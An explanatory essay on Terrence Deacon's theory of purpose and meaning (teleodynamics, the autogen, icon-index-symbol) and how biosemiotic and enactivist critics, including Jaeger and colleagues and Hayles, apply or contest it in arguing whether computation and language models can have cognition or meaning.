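# Terrence Deacon's influence on biosemiotic and enactivist critiques of AI

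## What does Deacon say purpose and meaning are?

Terrence Deacon is a biological anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose first book, *The Symbolic Species* (1997), traces how language and the human brain evolved together. *Incomplete Nature* (2011) goes back to the origin of life and argues that purpose and meaning arise only in systems that work to keep themselves in existence.

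Several critics of artificial intelligence have taken up this idea. If Deacon is right, a machine with nothing of its own to lose has no purposes and means nothing by its output, however well it performs. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that cognition is not computation, draw on him.

Most of these critics are biosemioticians or enactivists. Biosemiotics, the field in which Deacon works, is the study of signs and interpretation in all living things, down to single cells. A biosemiotician might ask in what sense a trace of sugar is a sign of food for a bacterium. Enactivism is the view that cognition is an organism's activity of making sense of its world in order to stay alive, rather than the processing of representations. Enactivists use the term autopoiesis for a living system's continuous production of itself, including its own boundary. For example, a cell's chemistry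 makes the membrane that holds that chemistry in. They use precariousness for the condition of a system, such as a cell, that will cease to exist unless it keeps acting.

### Running down, self-organization and teleodynamics

Physicists have distrusted purpose because it seems to put causes after their effects. A bird gathers twigs to raise chicks, but chicks that do not exist yet cannot cause the gathering. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) traces this objection to Bacon and Spinoza and tries to answer it with thermodynamics. The answer builds on Deacon's *Incomplete Nature*, which sorts physical processes into three levels, each built from the one below.

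The lowest level in Deacon's account is homeodynamics, in which a system simply runs down to equilibrium. Sugar in tea, for example, spreads until its concentration is the same everywhere, and then the change stops. Nothing pulls the sugar towards that state.

Self-organization, or morphodynamics, is the next level. When a layer of oil is heated gently from below, the heat simply passes upward. With stronger heating, hot oil rises, cooler oil sinks, and the currents settle into a pattern of hexagonal convection cells. The hexagons form on their own because regular currents carry off heat faster than irregular ones and displace them. But the currents also reduce the temperature difference that drives them, so when the burner is turned off, the cells speed up their own disappearance.

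Deacon calls the third level teleodynamics, where self-organizing processes regenerate the constraints they need to exist. Each process supplies what another needs and keeps it from running to completion. Organisms are the obvious examples. Matter and energy constantly pass through them, but the constraints persist.

Constraint also explains the claim in *Incomplete Nature* that something absent can have effects. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, use the word for any reduction in the ways a process can unfold, so a constraint is a fact about what does not happen. Petrol burning in an open dish throws heat in all directions and moves nothing. In an engine, the cylinder walls block expansion in every direction but one, so the piston moves. The walls add no energy, but the burning petrol does work only because they exclude the other paths. García-Valdecasas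 and Deacon take from the biologist Stuart Kauffman the observation that getting work out of energy requires constraints, which themselves take work to build. An organism uses its constraints to do the work that builds those same constraints.

Constraints can also move from one material to another. Vertebrates carry oxygen in their blood with an iron-based molecule and many invertebrates with a copper-based one, but the function is the same. An end, on this account, is a general form that present constraints make likely, so no future event has to cause anything in the present. The word "absence" is useful mainly for organisms, where the form outlasts every piece of matter that carries it. It may seem too grand for the piston, which an engineer could explain entirely by the walls that are present.

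### The autogen

Deacon has worked since 2006 on a thought experiment called the autogen to show that such a system needs no special ingredient. In *How Molecules Became Signs*, Deacon (2021) models the autogen on a virus. A virus is a protein shell around genetic material, and it multiplies by using a cell's machinery. Unlike a virus, the autogen has no genes and no host.

An autogen starts with two catalysts, molecules that speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. Each speeds the production of the other from raw molecules nearby, so the numbers of both climb quickly. On its own, this process stops when the raw molecules run short and the catalysts drift apart. But if one of the reactions also produces molecules that assemble into a shell, as the proteins of viral shells do, the shell forms fastest where those molecules are most plentiful. That is around the catalysts, so the shell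 tends to close with some of them inside. Cut off from raw molecules, the enclosed catalysts stop reacting, and the autogen becomes inert.

Then something cracks the shell. If raw molecules are nearby, the spilled catalysts start reacting again, make more of each other and more tiles, and a new shell closes. If enough catalysts spill out, two autogens can form instead of one. If the catalysts scatter too far to meet again, the autogen does not re-form.

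Each process would bring itself to a stop without the other. Shell-building uses up its tiles unless catalysis replaces them, and catalysis loses its catalysts to drift unless the shell holds them in. Nobody had made an autogen when Deacon described it in 2021. In *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System*, a reply to sixteen commentaries on his 2021 article, Deacon (2023) predicts that researchers will eventually find something like it in sea water or deep petroleum deposits. He suggests screening for virus-like protein complexes that lack nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA.

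Deacon finds a minimal self in this chemistry. After enough cycles of damage and repair, every molecule may be new, but the mutual dependence of the two chemical processes persists and determines what belongs to the system, even while the shell is broken. He also finds a minimal norm. The system continues to exist only if repair succeeds, so success is good for the system itself.

A whirlpool has neither purpose nor meaning. Its shape comes from the draining water and the tub, and it speeds the draining. It may form again after a hand disturbs it, but it does no work against the hand. A candle flame, an example from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, comes closer because its heat vaporizes the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing to maintain its capacity to maintain itself. A thermostat fails for a different reason. It corrects departures from a set temperature, but a designer gave it that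 target, and the people in the house benefit from the correction, while the thermostat is no worse off if the house is cold.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon insist that no observer assigns the plus and the minus, because the system's disposition to repair itself results in its own survival. A sceptic can answer that every reaction in the autogen runs downhill in energy, as a hurricane does, and that "benefit" exists only in our description of it. They reply that hurricanes and crystals do not organize work against their own disruption. That physical difference is real, but it amounts to a norm only if a minimal norm requires nothing more than a system having its own persistence at stake, and no experiment with autogens would settle that.

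Froese (2021) raises an enactivist objection in *To understand the origin of life we must first understand the role*. He rejects "passive individualism", his term for the assumptions that life could consist in an inert form until something outside disturbs it, and that it could have begun as a single self-contained individual. The biosemiotician Don Favareau also wondered whether a system that waits for accidental breakages can be an agent. Deacon answers that seeds and spores also wait for outside triggers, and that a battery-powered toy moves but is no more alive than a dormant seed. For him, the source of the constraints on the release of energy matters, not the source of the energy or the push.

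The comparison with seeds gives Deacon limited support. He notes that a seed draws on stored energy, which the simple autogen lacks. A seed is also dormant for only part of an otherwise active life, whereas the sealed autogen is at rest because it has reached the state its activity leads to. It continues to exist when it stops acting, so by the enactivists' definition it is hardly precarious until it breaks.

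### From a norm to a sign

Deacon's account of meaning starts from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of sign. An icon refers to something by resembling it, as a portrait does. An index refers by a real connection, as a thermometer reading does. A symbol refers by convention or rule, as most words do. Deacon adds that whether something is a sign, and of which kind, depends on how it is interpreted. A portrait is an icon of its sitter, but a critic who studies the brushwork can read it as an index of the painter. An account of meaning therefore has to explain the interpreter, and Deacon asks what the simplest physical interpreter would be.

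Deacon's candidate is the plain autogen, which responds to every breakage in the same way. It therefore treats all damage as alike, which Deacon considers the most basic form of iconism. In the 2023 reply, he identifies the breach as the sign, the system's possible non-existence as what the sign represents, and the repair as the interpretation.

In a slightly more complex autogen, molecules of raw material stick to the shell and weaken it as they collect. The shell therefore tends to open where there is material to rebuild with. Lineages whose shells open at a good moment leave more copies, so natural selection tunes how many bound molecules it takes to open the shell. The bound molecules then work as an index of favourable surroundings.

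In the third version, a long chain molecule, something like RNA, gets caught inside the shell. Catalysts attach along it in an order that brings useful partners together and keeps harmful ones apart. The chain now supplies constraints that used to come from the catalysts' own chemistry, although it looks nothing like the network of reactions it regulates. The chain is Deacon's rough counterpart to a symbol. In his account, a self-repairing system already carried information before DNA and RNA took over that function, contrary to the common assumption in biology that information began with those molecules.

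Other biosemioticians objected to this. Howard Pattee, whose 1969 question "How does a molecule become a message?" is echoed in Deacon's title, replied most directly in his commentary "Symbol grounding precedes interpretation". He used the example of protein folding. A gene specifies a chain of amino acids, which folds by physical law into a protein that has a function. Pattee argued that this grounds the genetic symbol directly in the world, with no freedom or need for an interpreter, and that interpretation evolved only later, between symbols and actions. In *Toward a biosemiotics framework for AI*, Lacková Bennett (2025) goes further and treats folding as the minimal precondition for signs in general, but disagrees with Pattee on some points.

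Deacon replies that wherever we draw the line, we still have to explain how a molecule can be about anything. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Pattee's point that if physics fixes every step, "interpretation" seems to name no further cause. Deacon's account of RNA gives a better answer. He writes that outside a living cell, or a laboratory imitation of one, RNA is just an inert and delicate polymer. By the same reasoning, folding follows physical laws anywhere, but it carries out an instruction only inside a system that depends on the result.

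Kalevi Kull of the University of Tartu raised a different doubt in an abstract in Gatherings in Biosemiotics' *The Twenty-fifth Annual International Gathering in Biosemiotics* (2025). He asks whether "normative chemistry", a phrase he credits to Harold Morowitz and finds described in Deacon, is sufficient for signs. Kull thinks normativity itself requires a "semiotic space", which comes from a kind of doubling in which one thing becomes two yet remains one, unlike copying. He only sketches this argument, but if it holds up, Deacon has the order wrong, because normativity would depend on signs and so could not explain them.

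Deacon accepts that the autogen is very far from being a mind, and that many nested levels of interpretation must have evolved in between. He claims only that something of the basic pattern is present at every level, up to and including minds.

### Computing and thinking

Deacon applied these ideas to computers in a talk at New York University in March 2023, during a symposium with the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles. According to the abstract in *Recordings for N. Katherine Hayles and Terrence W. Deacon Event* (Coble, 2023), two oversimplifications hinder our understanding of how thought relates to computation.

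The word "information" covers three things: signal, reference and value. The text message "the bridge is out" has signal properties, such as its length and how predictable its characters are. It also refers to a bridge, and it has value for a driver heading that way but none for someone asleep in another country. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of 1948 measures only the signal, and Shannon wrote that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem. Deacon objects that people later let the measure of the signal stand in for reference and value. Sherman (2024), who has worked with Deacon for 26 years, offers a small piece of evidence in *Biosemiotics’ greatest potential contribution to biology*. In James Gleick's bestseller *The Information*, the word "information" appears over 500 times, "information about" eight times, and "information for" an interpreter never.

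Deacon argues that a symbol can stand for something absent and quite unlike itself only because this ability develops from icons and indices. The other oversimplification is to treat a symbol as a token that some convention maps onto a thing, which he calls a caricature of how language refers. He uses the genetic code as an illustration. A stretch of messenger RNA matches a carrier molecule by shape, which is a kind of likeness. The carrier has an amino acid attached to it, which is a real connection. Together, these two relations allow a sequence to specify a protein that it does not resemble.

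This is in some tension with Deacon's first book, *The Symbolic Species*. Bennett's *The semiotic life cycle and The Symbolic Species* summarizes that book as saying that symbol use begins with human language. Deacon allows for this by saying that the molecular hierarchy only loosely parallels the human one. The argument is also about how symbols first come to refer, and more is needed to show that nobody could learn to use existing symbols from others.

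### What Deacon inherited

Much of this predates *Incomplete Nature*. Kant described organisms as things whose parts produce one another. Hans Jonas, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), argued that a living being is concerned for its own existence because it has to keep renewing itself to exist. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced autopoiesis, though at first they held that purposes belong to an observer's description and not to the organism. Varela later moved towards Jonas's view, and Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) made the continuity of life and mind central to enactivism. So a critic who says only that a machine has nothing at stake is repeating Jonas and the enactivists, whether or not the critic cites Deacon. Some critics accused Deacon of drawing on Thompson and the philosopher Alicia Juarrero without proper credit, but a Berkeley investigation cleared him.

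Deacon's own, more specific contribution is the claim that two self-undermining processes, coupled in the right way, are necessary and sufficient for purpose, along with a chemical model, the autogen, in which one can check the claim step by step. García-Valdecasas and Deacon hold that autopoietic theories start from something like a cell and so take for granted the unity that needs explaining. The autogen is an attempt to derive that unity from ordinary chemistry. The layering of icon, index and symbol on top of the autogen is also Deacon's. It applies Peirce's terms to physical interpreters, which Peirce avoided discussing.

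## Why do Jaeger and colleagues say cognition is not computation, and what do they take from Deacon?

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) present one of the fullest arguments that draw on Deacon. They argue that every organism has to work out what matters in its situation before it can solve any problem, and that no algorithm can do this for itself.

They call this ability relevance realization. The term comes from one of the five, the Toronto cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argued that the need to explain this ability arises throughout cognitive science, and that it was becoming the criterion for what counts as cognitive. AI researchers have known a version of the difficulty since 1969 as the frame problem. The essay *Our Frame Problem*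 gives the example of someone making coffee, who does not consider whether an evil genius has poisoned the coffee pods because the possibility is irrelevant and never comes to mind. A robot that had to deduce that this and every other remote possibility were irrelevant would never make the coffee.

Jaeger and colleagues also use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world, because its rules define every possible position and move. Most of life happens in a large world, where nobody can list all the options. Someone choosing a career, for example, doesn't know all the jobs there will be, or everything that will turn out to matter about them.

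### The argument in six steps

The authors' case against computationalism, the view that agency and cognition are kinds of algorithmic computation, runs as follows:

1. Organisms live in a large world.
2. The features that are relevant in different situations have no property in common, and nobody can list them beforehand.
3. An algorithm works inside a frame, which specifies the goal, the options and the information that counts. Choosing a frame by algorithm takes a further frame, and so on without end.
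4. Therefore no set of formal rules can fully capture relevance realization.
5. Organisms, from bacteria to humans, do realize relevance.
6. Therefore agency and cognition are not, at heart, computational.

Jaeger and colleagues' argument rests mainly on the regress. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, described problem solving as a search for a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Most problems have far too many sequences to try, so people and programs rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a heuristic helps only after someone has settled the goal, which actions are available and which past cases resemble this one. Settling these things already requires a sense of what is relevant.

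Jaeger and colleagues argue in a footnote that giving a program several frames and a rule for switching between them only makes one larger frame, still fixed beforehand. They compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and ask why the world should be completely formalizable if mathematics is not. This is an analogy, not a proof, because Gödel's theorem applies only to formal systems.

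### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

In the constructive half of the article, Jaeger and colleagues try to show how organisms manage without a complete set of rules. Their simplest example is a bacterium swimming towards food.

The bacterium's enzymes drive the reactions that supply the materials for more enzymes. Each working part depends on others in the same cell to produce it, which Jaeger and colleagues, following many theoretical biologists, call organizational closure. From this they derive the bacterium's most basic goal, which is to keep producing itself and is intrinsic because nobody assigned it.

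To pursue its goal, the bacterium has to anticipate. It adjusts how often its flagella change their motion, and so swims up a nutrient gradient or away from a toxin. Its ancestors survived by responding in this way, so the response embodies an expectation that conditions will be better further on. The authors stress that the bacterium has no intentions or awareness. The expectation can be wrong, because outside the laboratory there is not always food at the top of the gradient.

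Suppose the sugar and a toxin lie in the same direction, so the bacterium has reasons both to approach and to keep away. Whatever it does, it ends up somewhere with different opportunities and dangers, and these change which goals are pressing and which actions are useful. Jaeger and colleagues call this three-way reshaping of goals, actions and opportunities a "trialectic". Over generations, selection keeps the patterns that work, and new ways of living appear that nobody could have listed in advance.

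Jaeger and colleagues do not consider bacteria cognitive. In their terms, a cognitive system can misrepresent the world and revise its model through experience, whereas a bacterium gets new models only through evolution. But they regard cognition as an elaboration of the agency that bacteria have, so if agency is not computation, cognition isn't either.

Vervaeke's earlier account described an agent dividing its resources between competing strategies, such as exploring for something better and exploiting what it has. In their 2024 article, Jaeger, Vervaeke and their colleagues call that account still "thoroughly computationalist", because it treats the division as an algorithm and takes the agent's goals for granted. They add the biology, and most of what they take from Deacon is in that addition.

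### What comes from Deacon

The article cites *Incomplete Nature* more than twenty times. These are the main claims, with the other people it cites for each:

| Claim | Cited beside Deacon |
|---|---|
| Constraints reduce the ways in which a process can unfold | Juarrero, Pattee, Mossio and others |
| Building and repairing constraints takes physical work | Kauffman |
| Something that is not there can have effects | Pattee and a co-author |
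| Flames, convection cells and hurricanes organize themselves but do not produce themselves | Kauffman, Hofmeyr and Djedovic |
| Such systems use up their energy source as fast as they can | Nobody |
| Constraints are a measure of order | Nobody |
| A living whole is less than the sum of its parts, because each part is restricted | Nobody |
| Motivation comes from fragility and mortality | Jonas, Varela, Thompson and others |
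| Only a few complex animals have mental representations of the future | Nobody |
| New levels of organization depend on work done at a lower level | Nobody |

None of these citations appears in the section that sets out the regress. Jaeger and colleagues base their claim that computation cannot fully capture an organism on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr, who refined Rosen's model. They never mention the autogen. They draw directly on Peirce when they compare their trialectic to the relation between a sign, its object and its interpretation.

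The six-step argument would be just as strong without Deacon. Most of the biology would remain too, since the ideas of closure, self-production and mortality all have other sources. Removing Deacon would most affect the article's late discussion of physics, where the authors explain how organisms can have purposes without any new force or law. There they follow Deacon in describing an organism by what its organization prevents, and in contrasting it with a storm that exhausts its own energy supply.

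The citations about mortality support a separate argument, that if nothing is good or bad for a system, nothing can be relevant to it. This argument does not depend on the regress. A robot that had to keep itself alive would have something at stake even if a program controlled it, and a system with nothing at stake would lack goals of its own even if the regress turned out to be harmless.

### Does the regress stop programs but not organisms?

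The lack of a complete theory of relevance does not prove that no program can realize relevance. Jaeger and colleagues' comparison with evolutionary fitness shows why. No trait makes an organism fit in every environment, yet variation and selection produce fit organisms, and programmers have long used simplified versions of that process to solve problems. According to a listener's notes on *Ep. 30* of his lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke makes a related distinction between a scientific theory of relevance, which he thinks is impossible, and a theory of how agents realize it.

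Organisms also get relevance wrong, as the bacterium does when it swims towards food that isn't there. A fair test is whether a program can pick out what matters about as well as an organism can, mistakes included. Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can mimic the process in part, and they describe their case as an incompleteness argument. But the claim that no formal model captures the whole process is much weaker than their closing claim that purely algorithmic systems able to think and act like humans are a "pipe dream".

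The regress argument may also prove too much, because if every choice of frame needed an earlier frame, organisms would be stuck as well. Jaeger and colleagues infer that organisms must choose frames in some way that is not algorithmic. In the bacterium, however, the regress seems to end with inherited receptors and reflexes, so the individual cell never has to work out that sugar matters. A machine could likewise begin with a frame from its designers or its training. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that evolution keeps producing possibilities that no earlier frame contained. That may be true of a lineage over many generations, but it doesn't distinguish an individual bacterium from a machine.

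Jaeger and colleagues distinguish simulating a process from showing that the process is itself a computation. Their conclusion that cognition is not computation is easier to defend if it rests on this distinction. Digestion is not computation, however well a computer models it, and the same may be true of cognition. But this reading leaves open how much of an organism's competence a computer could match.

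A reviewer of *Naturalizing relevance realization* on a researcher's blog raises a different objection, that the paper's notion of computation is too narrow. The reviewer proposes networks of communicating machines and "hypercomputation", which would go beyond anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. The reviewer thereby concedes a good deal to the paper, because if life is hypercomputational, as the reviewer concludes, the ordinary programs available to AI developers can't capture it.

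### Selection and training

Natural selection gave the bacterium its responses to sugar and toxins. Developers train AI systems in a loosely similar way, repeatedly adjusting them to make successful behaviour more likely. If selection can set a bacterium's norms, it is not obvious why training could not set a machine's.

Jaeger and colleagues answer in two footnotes about reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a numerical reward. They grant that such a system assesses outcomes and improves. But they say someone outside the system decides what to reward, and that "reward" is only a metaphor because the algorithm does not want anything. An organism's motivation, by contrast, comes from a continuous drive to persist.

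The drive to persist explains the difference between a bacterium and a trained model better than the outside origin of the model's target, which can't be the whole answer because the bacterium didn't choose its norms either. The bacterium's ancestors were already keeping themselves alive when selection acted on them, so selection refined responses that served the organisms. Training, by contrast, adjusts the numbers in a model whose survival depends on people keeping a copy and running the computers. This is close to Deacon's contrast between the autogen and the thermostat, and it is part of the argument from stakes.

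Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reach a similar view from the history of life. They attribute machines' apparent agency to the humans who made them and think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own. Kroner (2025), in *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, is more open to the possibility, and expects a theory that builds on Jaeger and colleagues to have implications for developing "enactive AI".

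The force of the argument from stakes depends on what "relevance" means. Jaeger and colleagues tie it to an agent's own goals. By that definition, a program with nothing at stake cannot realize relevance, even if it reliably finds the one symptom that matters in a patient's notes. But a doctor's judgement about symptoms isn't about the doctor's own survival either. Jaeger and colleagues admit in a footnote that the connection between the norm of staying alive and other norms is "not fully developed or understood". Without that connection, it is hard to see why a machine would need to care about its own survival to read the notes well.

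### Rosen's loop

An efficient cause is whatever makes a thing, and Rosen's argument about computation starts with the question of what produces that cause. A statue's efficient cause is a sculptor, who comes from outside the statue. In a cell, enzymes drive the chemical reactions, and other processes in the same cell make the enzymes. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation".

Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, consider the closure uncontroversial. The long dispute is over Rosen's inference that no computer model can completely capture a system with this closure. This inference is often called Rosen's conjecture, although Rosen offered a proof.

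Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answered with a construction. Rosen's model has three functions. Metabolism, *f*, turns outside materials, *A*, into the cell's network of reactions, *B*. Repair, *Φ*, uses *B* to rebuild *f*. Finally, *B* acts as a function in its own right and uses *f* to rebuild *Φ*:

*f*(*A*) = *B*  
*Φ*(*B*) = *f*  
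*B*(*f*) = *Φ*

Each function depends on another, and the same item has to serve as function, input and output. The lambda calculus, a formal language with the same power as a Turing machine, permits this because its functions can act on functions, including themselves. Replacing *B* and *Φ* by their definitions leaves one unknown:

*f* = ((*f*(*A*))(*f*))(*f*(*A*))

This equation has the form *f* = *G*(*f*), where *G* is the operation on the right-hand side. The fixed-point operator, a standard tool in the lambda calculus, solves every equation of this form. It gives a finite expression for *f*, from which *B* and *Φ* follow. In programming terms, one program outputs a second, which outputs a third, which outputs the first again.

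The cycle never halts. Mossio and colleagues suggest that Rosen's proof might hold if "computable" covered only programs that always halt, but standard computability theory also includes programs that run forever. They offer their solution as a proof that such programs exist and don't claim that it resembles a real metabolism.

Jaeger and colleagues accept the construction but deny that it harms their case. They appeal to what Hofmeyr calls the "starting problem". In a cell, the processes that build one another must all be present and interacting before any of them can work, whereas the lambda calculus only rewrites symbols. They agree that Rosen's claim "seems to be missing the point", and say that the real issue is formalizability. Longo, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, reviewed the article by Jaeger and colleagues.

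The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Mossio and colleagues already accept that a computer is unlike a cell, because no computer builds its own processor by running. They also suspect that life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as chaotic dynamics that step-by-step simulations do not reproduce. But if computability is not the issue, Rosen's proof no longer gives the 2024 argument much support. The argument's claim that life cannot be formalized then depends mainly on the regress, which has the difficulties already described.

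Enactivists have another reason to be wary of Rosen. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, argues that the proof assumes a living system can be modelled without considering time or what the system is made of, and that enactivists should reject both assumptions. The starting problem illustrates the conflict, since it arises only when timing and material matter.

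### Does biology need agency?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, challenge the biological side of the argument. They call agency a concept without a research programme, and argue that natural selection and complex feedback already explain what its advocates want it to explain. For instance, the gut bacterium *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when glucose runs low. Biologists understand this switch, which one can call a choice, as a genetic circuit with two stable states that they can model and test.

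DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone can infer an organism's goals from its behaviour. Animals reliably die, but nobody calls death their goal. Males of the small marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males kept from mating live longer. This behaviour makes sense as a way to produce offspring, but it fits poorly with Jaeger and colleagues' claim that an organism's principal goal is to keep itself alive.

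The two critics mainly target writers who treat agency as an explanation that mechanisms and selection cannot replace, such as Denis Walsh, who wrote the 2024 article with four others. They are gentler on Jaeger's other work, which defines agency by the way a cell maintains itself, but they think biologists can study that without the word "agency". Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, complains that the two critics "tilted at a broad target", but agrees that the boldest claims for agency need strong proof. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend a limited use of goals in biology because explanations that refer to goals can be shorter and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

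If all of an organism's goals come from selection, as DiFrisco and Gawne hold for organisms without complex nervous systems, then selection and the training of machines look alike again. Jaeger and colleagues think that selection needs self-producing organisms to act on, so it cannot be the source of their most basic goal. Deacon's autogen, which they do not use, would have been a good example for this reply, because it repairs itself before there are any competing lineages for selection to act on.

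## How are these ideas used to deny that language models understand?

In May 2026 Deacon told the interviewer Daniel Faggella that large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language, are a "deep fake" of intelligence. According to the episode summary of The Trajectory's *Terrence Deacon* (2026), he meant that LLMs can simulate language convincingly without wanting, knowing or caring about what is true.

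Deacon's comparison with deepfakes allows that a language model's output may be very good, since a deepfake video can be flawless and still show a speech that nobody gave. Two of his three denials follow from his theory. A model does no work to keep itself in existence, so nothing is good or bad for it, and it has no reason to want anything or to care about truth. His denial that it knows anything needs a further argument, because a system might keep track of facts without caring about them.

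Deacon does see uses for these systems. In *How to “Fall Up” into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, an episode of another podcast, Hunger for Wholeness, he compared them to writing, which worried Plato. Handing over our abilities to a tool can make us less independent, but it can also allow new kinds of shared intelligence.

### DNA for a culture

In *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025) argue that LLMs are neither autonomous intelligences nor mere programmed mimicry. They compare an LLM to DNA in four ways.

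The first idea is compression. DNA preserves patterns that were useful to a cell's ancestors, without describing the goal-directed processes it helps run. Training similarly compresses the regularities of human writing into a model's weights. Pourdavood and colleagues call the result "fossils" because it preserves relations between words but not the lives in which people used those words.

The second is externalization, which puts the patterns in a medium separate from the activity that produced them, so people can recombine them at little risk.

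The next step is decompression, in which people interpret an LLM's patterns. On this view, the patterns become meaningful only then, just as a gene does nothing until a cell reads it. Deacon had already called RNA outside a cell an inert polymer, and this view applies the same idea to text.

The last part is recursion. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a eulogy, discards most of it and reads one good phrase aloud at the funeral. Other people repeat the phrase and write it down, and a later model learns from their writing. Pourdavood and colleagues think LLMs can help a culture evolve in this way, by giving people new hypotheses about themselves to try out. Pourdavood called the framework biosemiotic in a Brussels talk announced by CLEA (2025), a research centre there.

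The analogy is imperfect. *Origin of symbol-using systems*, an article on genes and language, notes that cells turn DNA into proteins but never write DNA to express a meaning, so they depend on helpful mutations. People choose what to write for its meaning, so the feedback into a model's training text is partly deliberate. This makes the loop faster and less dependent on chance than the genetic one, but it doesn't affect the claim about what the model stores.

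A bigger difference is that a cell and its DNA depend on each other. DNA specifies the proteins that read it, and the cell dies without those proteins. An LLM is more like a library than a genome, because it does not produce the people who read it, and human culture existed without LLMs until a few years ago.

An LLM also does some of the reading itself. It can fit its output to a question that nobody has asked before, and people increasingly let it act on the result. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, mention users who have an LLM manage their calendar from departmental emails. If the software reads an email and moves a meeting, and nobody looks at the text it generates in between, Pourdavood and colleagues have to say that this text meant nothing, although it served the same purpose as a secretary's note. They could answer that the text gains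 its meaning when someone attends the meeting. But human interpretation explains less of what happened as the software takes more steps alone.

### How words come loose from the world

Researchers have long asked how the symbols in a computer could be about anything outside it, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi and Deacon proposed that words start out tied to events, and that researchers should instead explain how words become partly "ungrounded", so that people can combine them by rule.

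Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025) describe and criticize the proposal in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*. A word first works as a constraint, in Deacon's sense, on what people do together. Suppose a father says "up" each time he lifts his baby, and the baby learns to raise her arms. The sound is an icon because it resembles the earlier "ups", and an index because it goes with being lifted. Later she learns "down", "get up" and "up there", and begins to understand the words partly through their relations to each other. Eventually she understands "prices are up", though nothing has moved. Her words now form a system of their own, but in Deacon's version they can refer to things only if the system keeps its links to the icons and indices beneath it.

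A system that learns from text alone gets only the last stage of Deacon's model, without the earlier grounding from which words later become detached. Gregoromichelaki and Mills conclude that, on this model, the only explanation of an LLM's success is that it has learned correlations among words that let it simulate symbol use.

They find this implausible because LLMs pick up patterns of meaning and use them appropriately in tasks that people set. Some systems also generalize across text, images and sound without a separate process that attaches words to things. They add that if all this were simulation without meaning, grammar could work independently of meaning, which Noam Chomsky has argued and Deacon does not want to accept. They also doubt the account's starting point, because every example of an infant's "pure" icon or index turns out to involve symbols as well.

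Deacon can fairly answer the point about grammar by saying that the people who wrote the training text meant things by it, so a model could recover traces of meaning from form alone, which is roughly what "fossils" suggests. Systems that also learn from images are a harder problem for his argument. A photograph resembles its subject and physically results from it, so it can serve as both icon and index, and an argument about text alone does not cover a model trained on photographs. Deacon would have to rely on his claim that nothing is a sign without an interpreter, and argue that the model isn't one.

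Gregoromichelaki and Mills do not think that LLMs converse as people do. Most models stop learning once training ends, apart from temporary adjustments within a conversation, and have no body through which to learn from the physical world. But Gregoromichelaki and Mills regard the agency of AI systems as a matter of degree. They object to the critics' focus on missing "grounding", which they trace to an old separation of form from meaning that Deacon has kept.

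### Hayles against Deacon

N. Katherine Hayles, who debated Deacon at the 2023 New York symposium, agrees with much of his work but argues that LLMs have cognitive capabilities. Hayles's essay *Can computers create meaning* (2021) uses his account of how meaning develops from bacteria to humans. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles largely accepts Deacon's claim in *The Symbolic Species* that only humans think in abstract symbols at any length.

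Deacon and Hayles each gave a talk the day before the debate. Deacon's abstract, which Coble reproduces, ends by replacing Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with "I feel therefore I'm real". Hayles asked whether texts by the early model GPT-3 were recycled human writing with no meaning of their own or evidence of sentience. She advised readers to interpret such texts with their machine origin in mind and offered four strategies for doing so.

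Hayles makes the fuller case in the essay on cognitive modes, which defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. The essay gives five criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. Hayles thinks plants meet them, and that LLMs do too in a modified form. In this view, LLMs sense a "conceptual environment" made from human texts, interpret it through networks of correlations, vary their answers with the context, anticipate how people will react, and have learned to use language.

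An organism senses its physical surroundings because its survival depends on them, and Hayles drops that requirement for LLMs. To Deacon, this would remove the thing in dispute. Hayles replies that a system need not maintain itself if it lives in symbiosis with organisms that do, and that computers live this way with humans. She also argues that we should look at the whole lineage instead of the individual machine.

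Hayles's criteria concern how a system handles information, while Deacon's concern whether anything is at stake for it. Hayles gives the example of an 1853 experiment in which the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of frogs and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. The frogs still tried to wipe the acid off with a leg, and when Pflüger cut off that leg they used the other. Hayles classes this as non-cognitive because it shows no flexibility, anticipation or learning (though changing legs looks fairly flexible). By Deacon's standard the wiping at least has a purpose, since it protects living tissue. An LLM, by contrast, has plenty of flexibility but nothing to protect.

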